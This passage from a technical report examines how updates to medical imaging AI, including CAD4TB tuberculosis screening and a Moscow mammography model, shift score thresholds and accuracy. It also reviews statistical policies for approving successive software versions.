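With the old threshold, the new version would have found 17 more cases but required 570 more tests, about 34 for each extra case. A programme with spare laboratory capacity might choose that deliberately, but one without it would get an unplanned backlog.

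With the new threshold, the two versions performed about equally, even though the AUC had risen significantly, from 0.76 to 0.78. Most of the gain was at sensitivities between 25% and 75%, and a screening programme would not normally choose a threshold that misses so many cases.

The gain was also limited to people who had had TB before. Their AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.73, while the AUC for everyone else stayed at 0.81. Men aged 55 or over who had had TB were the only one of eight subgroups, defined by age, sex and history of TB, to improve significantly, from 0.63 to 0.72. Past TB can leave scars that look like active disease, which makes these X-rays harder to interpret. In Dhaka, both new products improved in every subgroup, but they too remained less accurate for older people and for people with a history of TB.

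WHO's 2014 target for a triage test, which decides who needs a laboratory test, was at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. WHO issued new target profiles in 2025. In Dhaka, the new version of each product met the 2014 target and the old one did not. In KwaZulu-Natal, no version met it at any threshold. One likely reason is that disease was easier to see in the Dhaka sample, where everyone had symptoms and most had been referred by a private doctor, than in the KwaZulu-Natal residents who came to a mobile camp. The Vietnamese X-rays cannot be used to test the target, because they come mainly from people whose X-rays a radiologist had already called suspicious.

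### Why the scores shift

Retraining can change the scores without changing how the images rank. A network trained in the usual way learns to give scores that match how often disease occurs among similar images in its training data. Suppose the first version learned from equal numbers of diseased and healthy X-rays, and the maker then adds field data until there are nine healthy X-rays for each diseased one. The odds of disease for every image fall to a ninth of what they were, which lowers the scores but keeps the images in the same order. An image that used to score 50 now scores 10, and one that used to score 80 now scores 31. Only images that used to score at least 86 now reach a threshold of 40.

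New labels can have a similar effect. If the old labels marked any abnormality in the lungs and the new ones mark only confirmed TB, X-rays that show old scars will score lower. A developer may also rescale the network's output before users see it. Fehr and colleagues point out that a change in the reference standard used for training may require a new threshold, while a change that only makes the software faster may not. Users can't tell which kind of change was made, because developers treat this information as proprietary.

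A third comparison of CAD4TB versions 6 and 7 helps to show what changed. Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, used X-rays of 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho, 288 of them with TB. The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.87. The three studies together give these pairs of thresholds:

| Place | Sensitivity to be kept | Threshold in version 6 | Threshold in version 7 |
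|---|---|---|---|
| KwaZulu-Natal | about 80% | 47 | 20 |
| South Africa and Lesotho | 90% | 52 | 21 |
| Dhaka | 90% | 62 | 50 |
| Dhaka | about 80% | 69 | about 80 |

When moving from version 6 to version 7, a programme in southern Africa would have had to lower its threshold by about 30 points, while one in Dhaka aiming for 80% sensitivity would have had to raise it by about 11. Both changes are consistent with version 7 stretching the scale, so that middling scores become low and high scores become higher. The stretching also means that a small error in the threshold changes sensitivity less. In Dhaka, raising the threshold by 7 points on version 6 lowered sensitivity from 90% to about 80%, while the same drop took 30 points on version 7.

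A conversion table based on these pairs would still be unsafe, because the new version did not change everyone's scores in the same way. In the study by Nzimande and colleagues, the version 6 threshold for 90% sensitivity was 51 for people who had had TB before and 52 for people who had not. In version 7, the thresholds were 38 and 16. With a single threshold of 21, version 7 would find more than 90% of the cases among people with a history of TB and fewer than 90% among the rest. Only 58 of the cases had such a history, so the figure of 38 is uncertain. The version 7 thresholds also differed between X-ray machines, from 7 to 39, though the highest comes from only 17 cases.

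### Recalibrating on local X-rays

The safest way to find a new threshold is to run the new version on stored local X-rays from people who also had a laboratory test. The programme decides what sensitivity it needs and sets the threshold so that the required share of confirmed cases has new scores above it. It then counts how many of all the people screened score above that threshold, to see whether the laboratory can test that many. The programme should confirm the result on a separate batch of X-rays.

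The stored X-rays also have to include people whom the old version scored as healthy, or the selection bias described earlier will hide the cases that version missed. Testing a random sample of these people is expensive because TB is rare.

The number of cases also limits how precisely a threshold and its sensitivity can be estimated. With 20 confirmed cases, the threshold for 90% sensitivity is the third-lowest score among them, so one unusual X-ray can move it a long way. Screening almost 10,000 people in KwaZulu-Natal found 99 cases, and the sensitivity, estimated at 79.8%, could plausibly have been anywhere from 70.5% to 87.2%.

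WHO's research programme on tropical diseases published a toolkit in 2021, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. According to Codlin and colleagues, it recommends first screening without the software to collect enough data to choose a threshold. Repeating this for every new version would be a lot of work. Fehr and colleagues leave open whether each update needs a new pilot study or whether running it on stored X-rays is enough. For most updates, a well-kept collection of local X-rays is probably sufficient, provided that the patients and machines have not changed much since the X-rays were collected.

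*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that Médecins Sans Frontières used in Manila when it introduced CAD4TB version 7. Radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%, for a laboratory test. The team ran the software on the same 641 X-rays and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would refer the same share of people. The team started with a threshold of 25 to catch more cases.

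The laboratory could take about 30 referrals a day from 87 people screened, and the threshold soon had to rise:

| Threshold | People screened | Referred by the software | Positive among those tested | Cases per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 37.5% | 6% | 23 |
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 15.2% | 49 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 17.4% | 42 |

The last change cut referrals by 79 per 1,000 people, but the programme also found 7 fewer cases per 1,000. The higher threshold may have missed them, or there may have been less TB in the neighbourhoods screened later. The difference is also just small enough to be chance. The programme could not tell which explanation was right, because it didn't routinely test people who scored below the threshold and had no symptoms.

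A programme that is upgrading could use the same method without laboratory results, by finding the threshold at which the new version refers as many people as the old one. This would keep the laboratory's workload steady, but the new version could miss more cases. In KwaZulu-Natal, version 5 referred 27% of people at a threshold of 40. To refer the same share, version 7 would need a threshold of about 25, where its sensitivity would be between the 79.8% it had at 20 and the 66.7% it had at 40. Matching referrals is reasonable for the first weeks after an upgrade, but only laboratory results can show whether the new version still finds enough cases.

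WHO has begun to address software versions more directly. Its 2021 recommendation was based on three products, all of which have since had new versions. In June 2025 it approved six products after an independent assessment, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). In September 2026, WHO (2026) announced that its prequalification programme, which checks the quality of medical products, would include TB screening technologies. WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices* describes the assessment of TB software as a pilot, open only to products WHO has already endorsed.

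In an earlier draft of the requirements, WHO (2024) asked makers to name the version of the algorithm, list what changed between versions and why, and justify any use of test results from an earlier version. This would provide much of the information that Fehr and colleagues want makers to share, but it would not include the threshold a clinic should use.

### Cases that the old version got right

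With the right threshold, a new version misses the same number of cases as the old one, but they may be different cases. In KwaZulu-Natal, version 5 at a threshold of 40 and version 7 at 20 each found 79 of the 99 cases. Fehr and colleagues do not report how many of these cases both versions found. The number must be at least 59, so version 7 may have missed anywhere from none to 20 of the cases that version 5 found.

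These new errors are the negative flips described earlier. They are most dangerous where staff have learned when to trust the model and no longer check it closely. This risk is lower where software replaces a reader in a mobile TB clinic, because nobody there reviews its answers one by one.

A measure called backwards trust compatibility shows how much of the old version's correct behaviour survives an update. It is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In this example, both versions have classified the same 1,000 X-rays:

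| | Old version right | Old version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version right | 870 | 60 | 930 |
| New version wrong | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, and compatibility is 870/900, or 96.7%. Another candidate could also be right on 930 X-rays but keep 895 of the old version's 900 correct answers, for a compatibility of 99.4%.

This compatibility measure depends on both versions' thresholds. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example in which two models both rank every patient perfectly, yet their compatibility can be anywhere from 50% to 100%, depending on the second model's threshold. A low figure may therefore mean only that the threshold needs moving.

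Ötles and colleagues propose rank-based compatibility, a measure that does not depend on a threshold. Like the AUC, it uses pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without, and a model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the patient with the outcome the higher score. The measure is the share of the old model's correctly ranked pairs that the new model also ranks correctly. In their example of 30 pairs, the old model ranks 26 correctly, the new model ranks 28 correctly, and both rank the same 25 correctly, so rank-based compatibility is 25/26, or 96%.

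A pure shift in scores leaves this figure at 100%, so anything lower is a change in ranking that no new threshold can undo. The two AUCs set a minimum for it:

(old AUC + new AUC − 1) / old AUC

In KwaZulu-Natal, CAD4TB version 5 had an AUC of 0.78 and version 7 had an AUC of 0.80. These figures imply that version 7 also correctly ranked at least (0.78 + 0.80 − 1)/0.78, or 74%, of the pairs that version 5 ranked correctly. The true share is probably much higher.

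Ötles and colleagues also tested whether developers can train for compatibility. They used records of 8,577 intensive-care patients to predict deaths in hospital, training the original model on a small set of patients and the updates on a larger one. They trained the updates to minimize both the usual error and a penalty that grows when the new model reverses a pair of patients that the old one had ranked correctly. With equal weight on the error and the penalty, compatibility rose from 0.947 to 0.966, so the share of correctly ranked pairs lost in the update fell from 5.3% to 3.4%.

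The AUC was 0.009 lower with the penalty. This difference was not statistically significant, but the plausible range is from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011, so improving compatibility may have really lowered the AUC. The models were simple weighted sums of entries in patient records, and the method has not yet been shown to have the same benefit in large image networks. The group did not test whether clinicians work better with a more compatible update, and they say that nobody yet knows what counts as a good score.

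A hospital can get much of the practical benefit without special training. It can run both versions on the same laboratory-confirmed X-rays, each at its own threshold, and have a clinician review the cases that the old version found and the new one misses. If most of these cases come from one machine or one group of patients, the hospital can warn its staff before the upgrade or keep the old version for those patients.

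## Mammography in Moscow: five tests of one model as it was updated

Moscow's Center for Diagnostics and Telemedicine had a say in which version of a model clinics installed, unlike the researchers who compared versions of TB software. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center tested one commercial model, Celsus Mammography, from version 0.14 to version 0.18. The model marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and gives each breast a score from 0 to 1 for the probability of cancer. It is one of 52 AI models in a city programme that began in 2020, and Moscow's compulsory health insurance began paying for its use in January 2023.

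Vasilev and colleagues credit the model's improvement to collaboration between its developers, the testers and the radiologists who used it.

### What each stage could stop

| Stage | Material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Functional test | 4 mammograms | Meets every published requirement |
| Accuracy test | 100 mammograms, half with disease | AUC of at least 0.81, and no measure more than 10% below the maker's claim |
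| Technical monitoring | All studies, every month | Defects in fewer than 10% of studies |
| Expert review | 20 studies a month, later 80 | None |
| Radiologists' feedback | Voluntary answers | None |

The functional test is an easy way to reject unfinished products. Version 0.14 failed it because its output lacked a "research only" label and marked findings in colour, which is hard to see on the monochrome screens that mammogram readers use. The developer corrected both faults.

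The accuracy test decided whether the model could enter the clinics. The required AUC of 0.81 is the lower end of the plausible range for radiologists. Comparing results with the maker's claims catches exaggeration, but a maker who claims less can pass more easily. Version 0.14 fell short of both the required AUC and Celsus's claims, with a sensitivity of 62% against the claimed 72%.

Technical monitoring ran from March 2021 to December 2022 and covered about 593,000 studies from 112 clinics and hospitals. Each month, the centre counted the studies for which the model gave no result or analysed only some of the four images. If either kind of defect exceeded 10%, the centre advised the developer to find the cause and update the model. The average defect rate fell from 9.0% to 1.0%. Better software can't explain the whole drop, because some defects came from wrongly configured mammography machines,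 technicians' settings and faults in the city's image archive.

The last two stages could not stop anything. The centre considered radiologists' opinions too subjective for a pass mark and treated them as recommendations.

The centre also repeated the accuracy test only when the developer had changed the model's design. After a correction to the code, it just continued monitoring. Monitoring could miss a serious fault, because a small change in how software processes an image can shift every score, as in Grampian, while the model still returns a complete result. Even for the larger updates, it is unclear whether the centre repeated the test before the new version was installed. The developer installed version 0.16 in the ninth month of monitoring, and Vasilev and colleagues describe monitoring as continuing without interruption during updates of this kind.

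### The five results

| Test | Version | Main changes | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | – | 0.73 | 62% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.15 | More training images, new image processing, new network parts | 0.81 | 68% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.16 | More training images, new types of finding, new way of combining scores | 0.91 | 84% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.17 | More training images, new network design, more types of finding | 0.94 | 92% | 78% |
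| 5 | 0.18 | Not described | 0.91 | 85% | 93% |

The improvement from the first test to the fourth is too large to be chance. The model found 31 of the 50 diseased cases in the first test and 46 in the fourth. The plausible ranges for its sensitivity, 48% to 74% and 81% to 97%, do not overlap.

The evidence is much weaker for the update that got the model into the clinics. Version 0.15 found three more diseased cases than version 0.14, and both versions wrongly flagged the same number of healthy ones. Version 0.15's AUC was exactly at the pass mark, but with only 100 mammograms, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.72 and 0.90. A model with a true AUC of 0.76 would pass this test roughly one time in six.

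In the fourth test, the model classified four more diseased cases correctly than in the third, but four fewer healthy ones, so it was right on 85 of the 100 mammograms both times. The higher sensitivity may therefore reflect only a different threshold. If the loss of specificity were real and carried over to the clinics, eight extra false alarms per 100 healthy women would come to roughly 30,000 a year, since Moscow sent the model about 423,000 studies in 2022, most of them from healthy women.

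The fall in sensitivity from 92% to 85% in the last test may also be due to chance. If two versions are equally sensitive and each reads 50 diseased cases, their results will differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

The last test's sensitivity and specificity, 85% and 93%, are impossible with 50 diseased and 50 healthy cases. Each case would be worth two percentage points, so both figures would have to be even. The test must have used a different set of mammograms, or the old set with some left out. Vasilev and colleagues base their headline improvement, a rise in AUC from 0.73 to 0.91, on the first and last tests, so it may compare scores on different mammograms.

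### A new threshold for every version

For each test, the centre chose the threshold that gave the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Zinchenko, Arzamasov and colleagues explain in *Methodology for Conducting Post-Marketing Surveillance of Software as a Medical Device* (2022) that the centre uses this rule to make results comparable. They add that screening calls for a threshold with higher sensitivity, so the tested threshold may not suit the clinics.

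Choosing a threshold on the same images used to measure accuracy overstates that accuracy, because the threshold is partly fitted to chance features of those images. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) simulated a test whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%. Both appeared to be about 90% in studies of 40 people and 86% in studies of 200. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect by repeatedly drawing samples from real data. In samples of 500 people, about 50 of them depressed, the questionnaire's sensitivity looked 2.2 percentage points too high on average.

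In Moscow, the bias is probably only a few points, and it affected every version, so it can't explain the rise over the first four tests. The more practical problem is that each version was tested at its own best threshold, so the tests could not show what would happen if clinics installed a new version and kept the old threshold. The TB programmes could have lost cases that way.

### How many diseased cases a comparison needs

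A maker might want to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real fall and 5% chance of a false alarm. If each version reads different images, the maker would need about 680 diseased cases per version, or nearly 1,400 in all, whereas the Moscow test had 50.

Both versions can instead read the same images. Only the cases on which they disagree then help to show which is better, so the number needed depends on how often they disagree:

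| Cases only the old version finds | Cases only the new version finds | Diseased cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | about 155 |
| 7% | 2% | about 280 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | about 690 |

The last row assumes that the two versions' errors are unrelated. Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024) appear to make the same assumption in an example in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*. They calculate that comparing a program that is right 95% of the time with a radiologist who is right 90% of the time requires 438 patients if both read the same images, or 435 in each of two groups if they read different images. Successive versions of one model usually share many of their errors, so comparing them should require fewer images than comparing a program with a person.

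The centre ran several versions on the same mammograms, so it could have counted the cancers that each new version found and the previous one missed, and vice versa, but Vasilev and colleagues report only the totals.

Moscow also had enough patients for a much larger test. Radiologists had rated 1,771 of the monitored studies as highly suggestive of cancer and another 13,273 as suspicious, and the centre could look up biopsy results in the city's cancer registry. The centre would also have had to follow up a random sample of the women whose mammograms looked normal, to avoid selection bias.

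A larger set could also have been more varied. The 100 test mammograms dated from 2018 to early 2020 and came from three makes of machine, while the clinics used ten. Two radiologists had to agree on every case, which probably excluded some of the hardest ones. A model could score the same on these images while getting worse on images from newer machines.

Small test sets are common in medical imaging. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined papers from a leading 2023 conference in the field. For image classification, the median test set had 500 images and the median gain in accuracy was one percentage point. They estimated that 86% of these papers had more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming that the new method was better. Showing a gain of one point would take at least 4,000 images. *Machine learning for medical imaging* compared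 scores on two test sets in eight contests and found that the differences between the sets were often larger than the gap between the winner and the rest of the top tenth. The Moscow model's overall gain was far larger than one point, so this criticism applies to the individual updates, not the whole series.

### Using the same test set again

Using a test set to choose between versions of a model can inflate the chosen version's score, even if nobody trains on the test set. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate versions, each with a true sensitivity of 85% and with unrelated errors. On 50 diseased cases, the best of the 20 will score about 94% on average, and the best of five about 91%. On new diseased cases, the chosen version will find 85% on average. Real candidates share many errors, which makes the effect smaller.

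In *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018) simulated a developer repeatedly adjusting a model and testing it on the same data. The model came to fit the test set too closely, even when the developer saw only one overall score each time.

Detailed scores can even reveal the answers to a test set. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* describes a contest with a public test set of 198 patients. The contest website showed each entrant's score to five digits, and one entrant used these scores to work out the correct answer for every patient. Several others copied the method and got perfect scores.

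*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 contests where entrants tested their models repeatedly on one set of data and the organisers ranked them on another. This is only partly reassuring for Moscow, because chance affects a score from 100 images more than one from thousands.

The centre published all five results, so it did not pick the best of many official tests. But the 100 mammograms are now public, so any developer can test new versions on them privately as often as they like. Nothing suggests that Celsus did so. If the fifth test used new mammograms, its AUC of 0.91 is a sign that most of the earlier gain was real.

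A testing centre can reduce the risk by keeping its images private, replacing some of them regularly and telling the developer only whether a version passed. The next section covers statistical rules for reusing test data, such as those in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022).

### Whether feedback improved the model

Feedback changed what the model did. Radiologists asked for functions they needed in their work, and version 0.16 added a classification based on the standard scale for reporting mammograms. The failed accuracy test also had an effect, and the developer made at least six changes in the following month. In most of its comments on the testing, the developer indicated that outside tests motivated it to improve the model.

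It is much harder to tell whether feedback made the model more accurate. Versions 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17 each combined more training images with changes to the model's design, and either could have raised the scores without any comments from radiologists. The developer could have separated these two effects by retraining the old design on the new images and the new design on the old ones. Measuring the effect of feedback would have required a similar model developed over the same period without feedback, and there was none.

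The new training images could also have caused error amplification if they came from the clinics, where radiologists read each mammogram after the model.

Two of the nine authors worked for Celsus, and most of the others worked for the centre that had designed the tests. Both groups had an interest in showing that the process worked, though this is no reason to doubt the scores. Vasilev and colleagues did not measure how many cancers the programme detected, how many women it recalled, or how many cancers appeared between screenings, which they list as a limitation. The rise in the model's test scores therefore does not show whether women in Moscow benefited.

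### When the reviewer changes

For the monthly review, one experienced radiologist scored a random sample of the model's results. In 2022, a result scored 100 if the radiologist fully agreed with it, 50 if the model had missed some of the findings, 25 for a false alarm and 0 if the model had missed the disease. The average score rose from 63.4 to 72.0 but dipped in months 15 and 16. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the dip to a new radiologist taking over in month 15.

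A stricter reviewer could lower the score without any change in the model. Such drift in the labels can equally hide a decline or create an apparent improvement. But the developer also installed version 0.17 in month 15, which had the lowest specificity of the five versions. More false alarms would lower the score too, so the dip could have come from the reviewer, the update or both.

The centre could have separated the two by asking the old and new reviewers to score the same month's sample. It could also have kept a few dozen older results and asked each new reviewer to score them without knowing which version of the model had produced them. If the new reviewer scored these results lower than the old one had, the difference would show how much stricter the new reviewer was.

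The monthly samples were also too small to measure modest changes. If 60% of results scored 100 and 40% scored 25, the average from a sample of 80 would be accurate to within about eight points, a margin nearly as large as the whole rise over the period. Chetverikov, Arzamasov and colleagues (2023), in *Approaches to Sampling for Quality Control of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research*, explain that the centre chose 80 to detect technical defects. If a tenth of all studies had a defect, a sample of 80 would contain more than two defective studies 99% of the time.

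A sample of that size contains very few cancers. Over 22 months, the reviewers checked 1,160 studies, of which radiologists had rated only 42 as suspicious or highly suggestive of cancer. The score therefore depended mostly on how the model handled studies without suspicious findings.

### Agree or disagree

Radiologists who used the model could click a button to agree or disagree with its result. The 33 who did so gave 8,406 answers and agreed 79.2% of the time. Answering was voluntary, and the number of answers equals only about 1.4% of the number of studies the model processed, so the agreement rate may reflect the cases that radiologists felt strongly about.

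The agreement rate does not measure the model's accuracy. Radiologists rated 90% of the monitored studies with a recorded rating as normal or benign, so a program that called every mammogram healthy would agree with them about 90% of the time. The radiologists had also seen the model's answer before they gave their own, which may have raised agreement.

A "disagree" click doesn't identify the model's error. The model may have missed a cancer, flagged a healthy breast, marked the wrong place or called a benign lump malignant, and each error needs a different correction. In the Ohio design, by contrast, radiologists moved or deleted the marks themselves, which produced labels that a developer could train on.

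Developers want this information. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 21 radiologists and AI experts in Thailand for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, and one of the AI experts warned that errors persist without feedback. Choosing from four or five kinds of error on a form would take a radiologist only a few seconds longer than pressing a single button. If the software also recorded the model's version, the developer could see whether an update had reduced one kind of error and increased another.

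An expert could still reread the 1,745 Moscow studies on which the model and the radiologist disagreed. The expert would also need to reread a random sample of the studies on which the two agreed, because any cancers that both missed would be among the agreements.

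## Statistical rules for approving a series of updates

The Moscow centre tested each version of its mammography model separately. A maker who updates a model every few months also needs to know the cumulative effect of the updates, because a model can get steadily worse even though every update passes a reasonable test. Statisticians call this decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be not much worse than the last one.

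Suppose a rule accepts any new version that is at most 2 percentage points less accurate than the current one. If each of ten successive updates loses the full 2 points, accuracy falls from 90% to 70% even though every update passes.

A useless update can pass a test by luck, and the chance that at least one will pass grows with the number tested. Suppose a maker tests twenty useless updates, each on new, independent data at the 5% level, so that each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

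### Five approval policies

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, looked for an automatic rule that would prevent both problems. In their simulations, a new version is acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity is more than 5 points below the old version's and at least one of the two is higher. They compared five policies, along with never updating at all:

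- **Approve everything.** Each new version replaces the old one without a test.
- **Compare with the latest.** A new version must prove acceptable, at the 5% level, compared with the version now in use.
- **Compare with the original.** The test is the same, but the comparison is always with the first version.
- **Fixed error budget.** A new version must prove acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and the maker can take only a limited total risk of wrong approvals.
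- **Earned error budget.** The comparisons are the same, but the maker may take more risk after proving real improvements.

Comparing each new version with the original prevents the slide from 90% to 70%, because no version below 88% would be acceptable. But this comparison does not protect later gains. If the model had improved to 95%, a version with 89% accuracy could still replace it.

The fixed-budget policy works in rounds, which could be months:

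1. The maker freezes a new version and sets a maximum waiting time, such as five rounds.
2. In each round, the maker collects new labelled cases and runs the waiting version and the approved versions on them.
3. The maker compares the waiting version with the approved ones, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison it fails.
4. If the waiting version passes every comparison, it goes into use. If it has not done so by the end of its waiting time, the maker drops it.

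Each new version uses part of the error budget, which is the allowed chance that an unacceptable version passes. In the simulations, the versions tested over about 15 rounds shared a budget of 20%. An even split gives each version a little over 1%, compared with 5% under the simpler tests. Because testing stops at the first failure, the maker need not divide a version's share among its comparisons. Once a test is more than 15 rounds old, its share becomes available again.

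This limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any such window. A bad approval is one where the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The limit applies to each window, not to the model's lifetime, so over 200 rounds the policy could allow two or three bad approvals on average.

Under the earned-budget policy, the maker also looks for benchmarks, which are approved versions that have proved better than the previous benchmark with no allowance for losses. One new benchmark within the window doubles the budget, and two triple it. Ordinary approvals do not increase the budget, because a maker could collect them by switching back and forth between two similar versions.

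### Bad approvals in the simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each simulated scenario 50 times. In one, the model deteriorated over 200 rounds. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Each step was acceptable, but after two steps both measures were 1.25 points lower. In another scenario, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

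| Policy | Steady decline: updates approved | Bad approvals | Final sensitivity | Alternating: updates approved | Bad approvals | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 0 | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | – | – | – | 98 | 15 | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest | 8.9 | 1.18 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 1.2 | 0.06 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 6.3 | 74.9% |
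| Fixed error budget | 1.0 | 0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 0 | 79.9% |
| Earned error budget | 0.9 | 0 | 77.7% | 1.9 | 0 | 79.9% |

The figure for bad approvals is the highest average number in any window. In the steady decline, approving every update eventually produced a useless model, so the group left that policy out of the results.

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed bio-creep when the proposals steadily got worse. Comparing each update with the original worked badly when the proposals alternated, because almost any version could beat the weak first one. Only the two budget policies did well in both cases. Feng and colleagues designed the steady decline to be a hard test, and they think a maker is unlikely to submit only bad updates. But a maker might propose slightly worse versions in good faith, for example to make the model cheaper or simpler.

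### The cost of strict rules

A rule that is slow to approve bad updates also delays good ones. Feng and colleagues measured this effect in two further scenarios. In one, each proposal was 4 points better on both measures than the version in use. In the other, the maker kept retraining a simple model on a growing set of data, so the early updates brought large gains and the later ones very little.

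| Policy | Large improvements: average sensitivity | Final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 68.2% | 68.2% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Fixed error budget | 75.3% | 80.1% | 82.5% | 95.2% |
| Earned error budget | 75.7% | 80.2% | 82.5% | 95.4% |
| Compare with the latest | 77.1% | 80.2% | 84.0% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 80.3% | 84.5% | 95.8% |
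| Approve everything | 79.0% | 80.3% | 92.2% | 95.8% |

The policies that allowed updates ended at almost the same sensitivity, so the drawback of the stricter ones was delay. The group reports in the text a 4% gap between the final models under the earned budget and under the comparison with the latest version, but their table shows no such gap. With large improvements, the fixed budget would have missed 37 more cases per 1,000 patients with the disease than approving everything, and 18 more than comparing with the latest version. It would still have found 71 more than never updating.

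When the data grew over time, most of the delay came from using any test, rather than from how strict it was. The simple tests lowered average sensitivity by about 8 points compared with approving everything, and the stricter budgets lowered it by only about 2 points more. The objection to strict rules is therefore strongest when a model is already failing, since every round of waiting then harms patients. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the model thoroughly every couple of years, and an automatic policy could handle the updates in between.

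### Why the guarantees need good labels and stable data

The guarantees hold only if the labelled cases represent current patients and the labels are correct. If experts see the current version's output before they label an image, they may accept some of its errors as correct. A new version that avoids those errors is then marked wrong, so it can score lower than the current version even if it is more accurate, as with the faulty references described earlier.

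The simulations also supplied hundreds of labelled cases per round in most scenarios. Few of the programmes described so far collect that many.

Stable data matter because the policies use past cases to predict which version will do better in future. The group tested this by making performance rise and fall over time. When the performance of all versions rose and fell together, the fixed budget still worked. When it rose and fell at different times for different versions, a bad update could look better for a while. In that case, the policy approved 0.8 updates on average, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating.

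Replying to critics in *Rejoinder to Discussions on “Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software”*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) agreed that their work needs substantial extensions to show whether such policies are safe in practice.

### Approving updates while conditions change

In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) limits the average loss, a score for the model's errors, over the whole period instead of limiting bad approvals. The method also lets the model abstain, for a fixed penalty, and the patient then goes to a human expert or for another test.

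Several approval strategies run side by side, including approving everything, repeated testing, a strategy designed for constant change, and abstaining for every patient. All start with equal weight. After each round, the procedure multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−λ × loss), where λ sets the speed of learning, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If λ is 1.6 and two strategies have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 in each round, the better one has 58% of the weight after one round and 96% after ten. The system combines the strategies according to their weights, so it abstains for patients some of the time and otherwise averages the predictions of the approved versions.

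Feng proved that the average loss cannot exceed the loss from always abstaining plus a chosen margin. In the simulations, the margin was 60% of the loss from always abstaining, so the guarantee is loose. Feng also assumed that no version's average loss can jump by more than a known amount between rounds, and an abrupt scanner upgrade like Grampian's might cause a larger jump.

The method performed better than its guarantee. The best simple strategy varied across four simulated settings, two with changing data and two with stable data, but a version of the method that combined 12 strategies matched or beat the best simple one in each setting. On ten years of intensive-care records, the loss of a model that predicted deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10 without updates. The method kept the average loss at about 0.08, as repeated testing did, while approving every update achieved 0.075. On these records,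 the method therefore protected against a bad choice of strategy but did not beat the simpler ones.

The method still needs correct labels for a representative sample in every round. It also abstains at random, so an easy case is as likely to go to an expert as a hard one.

When conditions change, a maker may have to replace the test set as well as the model, and a higher score could then come from either. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, a proposal by FDA researchers, separate the two by also running the old version on the new test set:

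- **Learning** is the new version's score on the new set minus the old version's score on the new set.
- **Potential** is the old version's score on the old set minus its score on the new set.
- **Retention** is the new version's average score on earlier test sets, with recent sets counting more.

The change in the reported score equals learning minus potential. If the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 but the old version also scores 0.8 on the new set, learning is zero and the score rose because the new set is easier. In an experiment with chest X-rays from changing groups of patients, the model's highest AUC came at the step with the lowest potential, so an easier test set probably explained much of that result. The same check could have shown whether the fifth Moscow result reflected a better model or different mammograms.

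### When the maker reuses test data

The 2019 policies test each version on new cases. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* covers makers who have only one test set. In its first simulation, a maker started with the best possible model and tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases (the size of the Moscow test set). Testing each change at the 10% level, with no correction for reuse, led to at least one worse model in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

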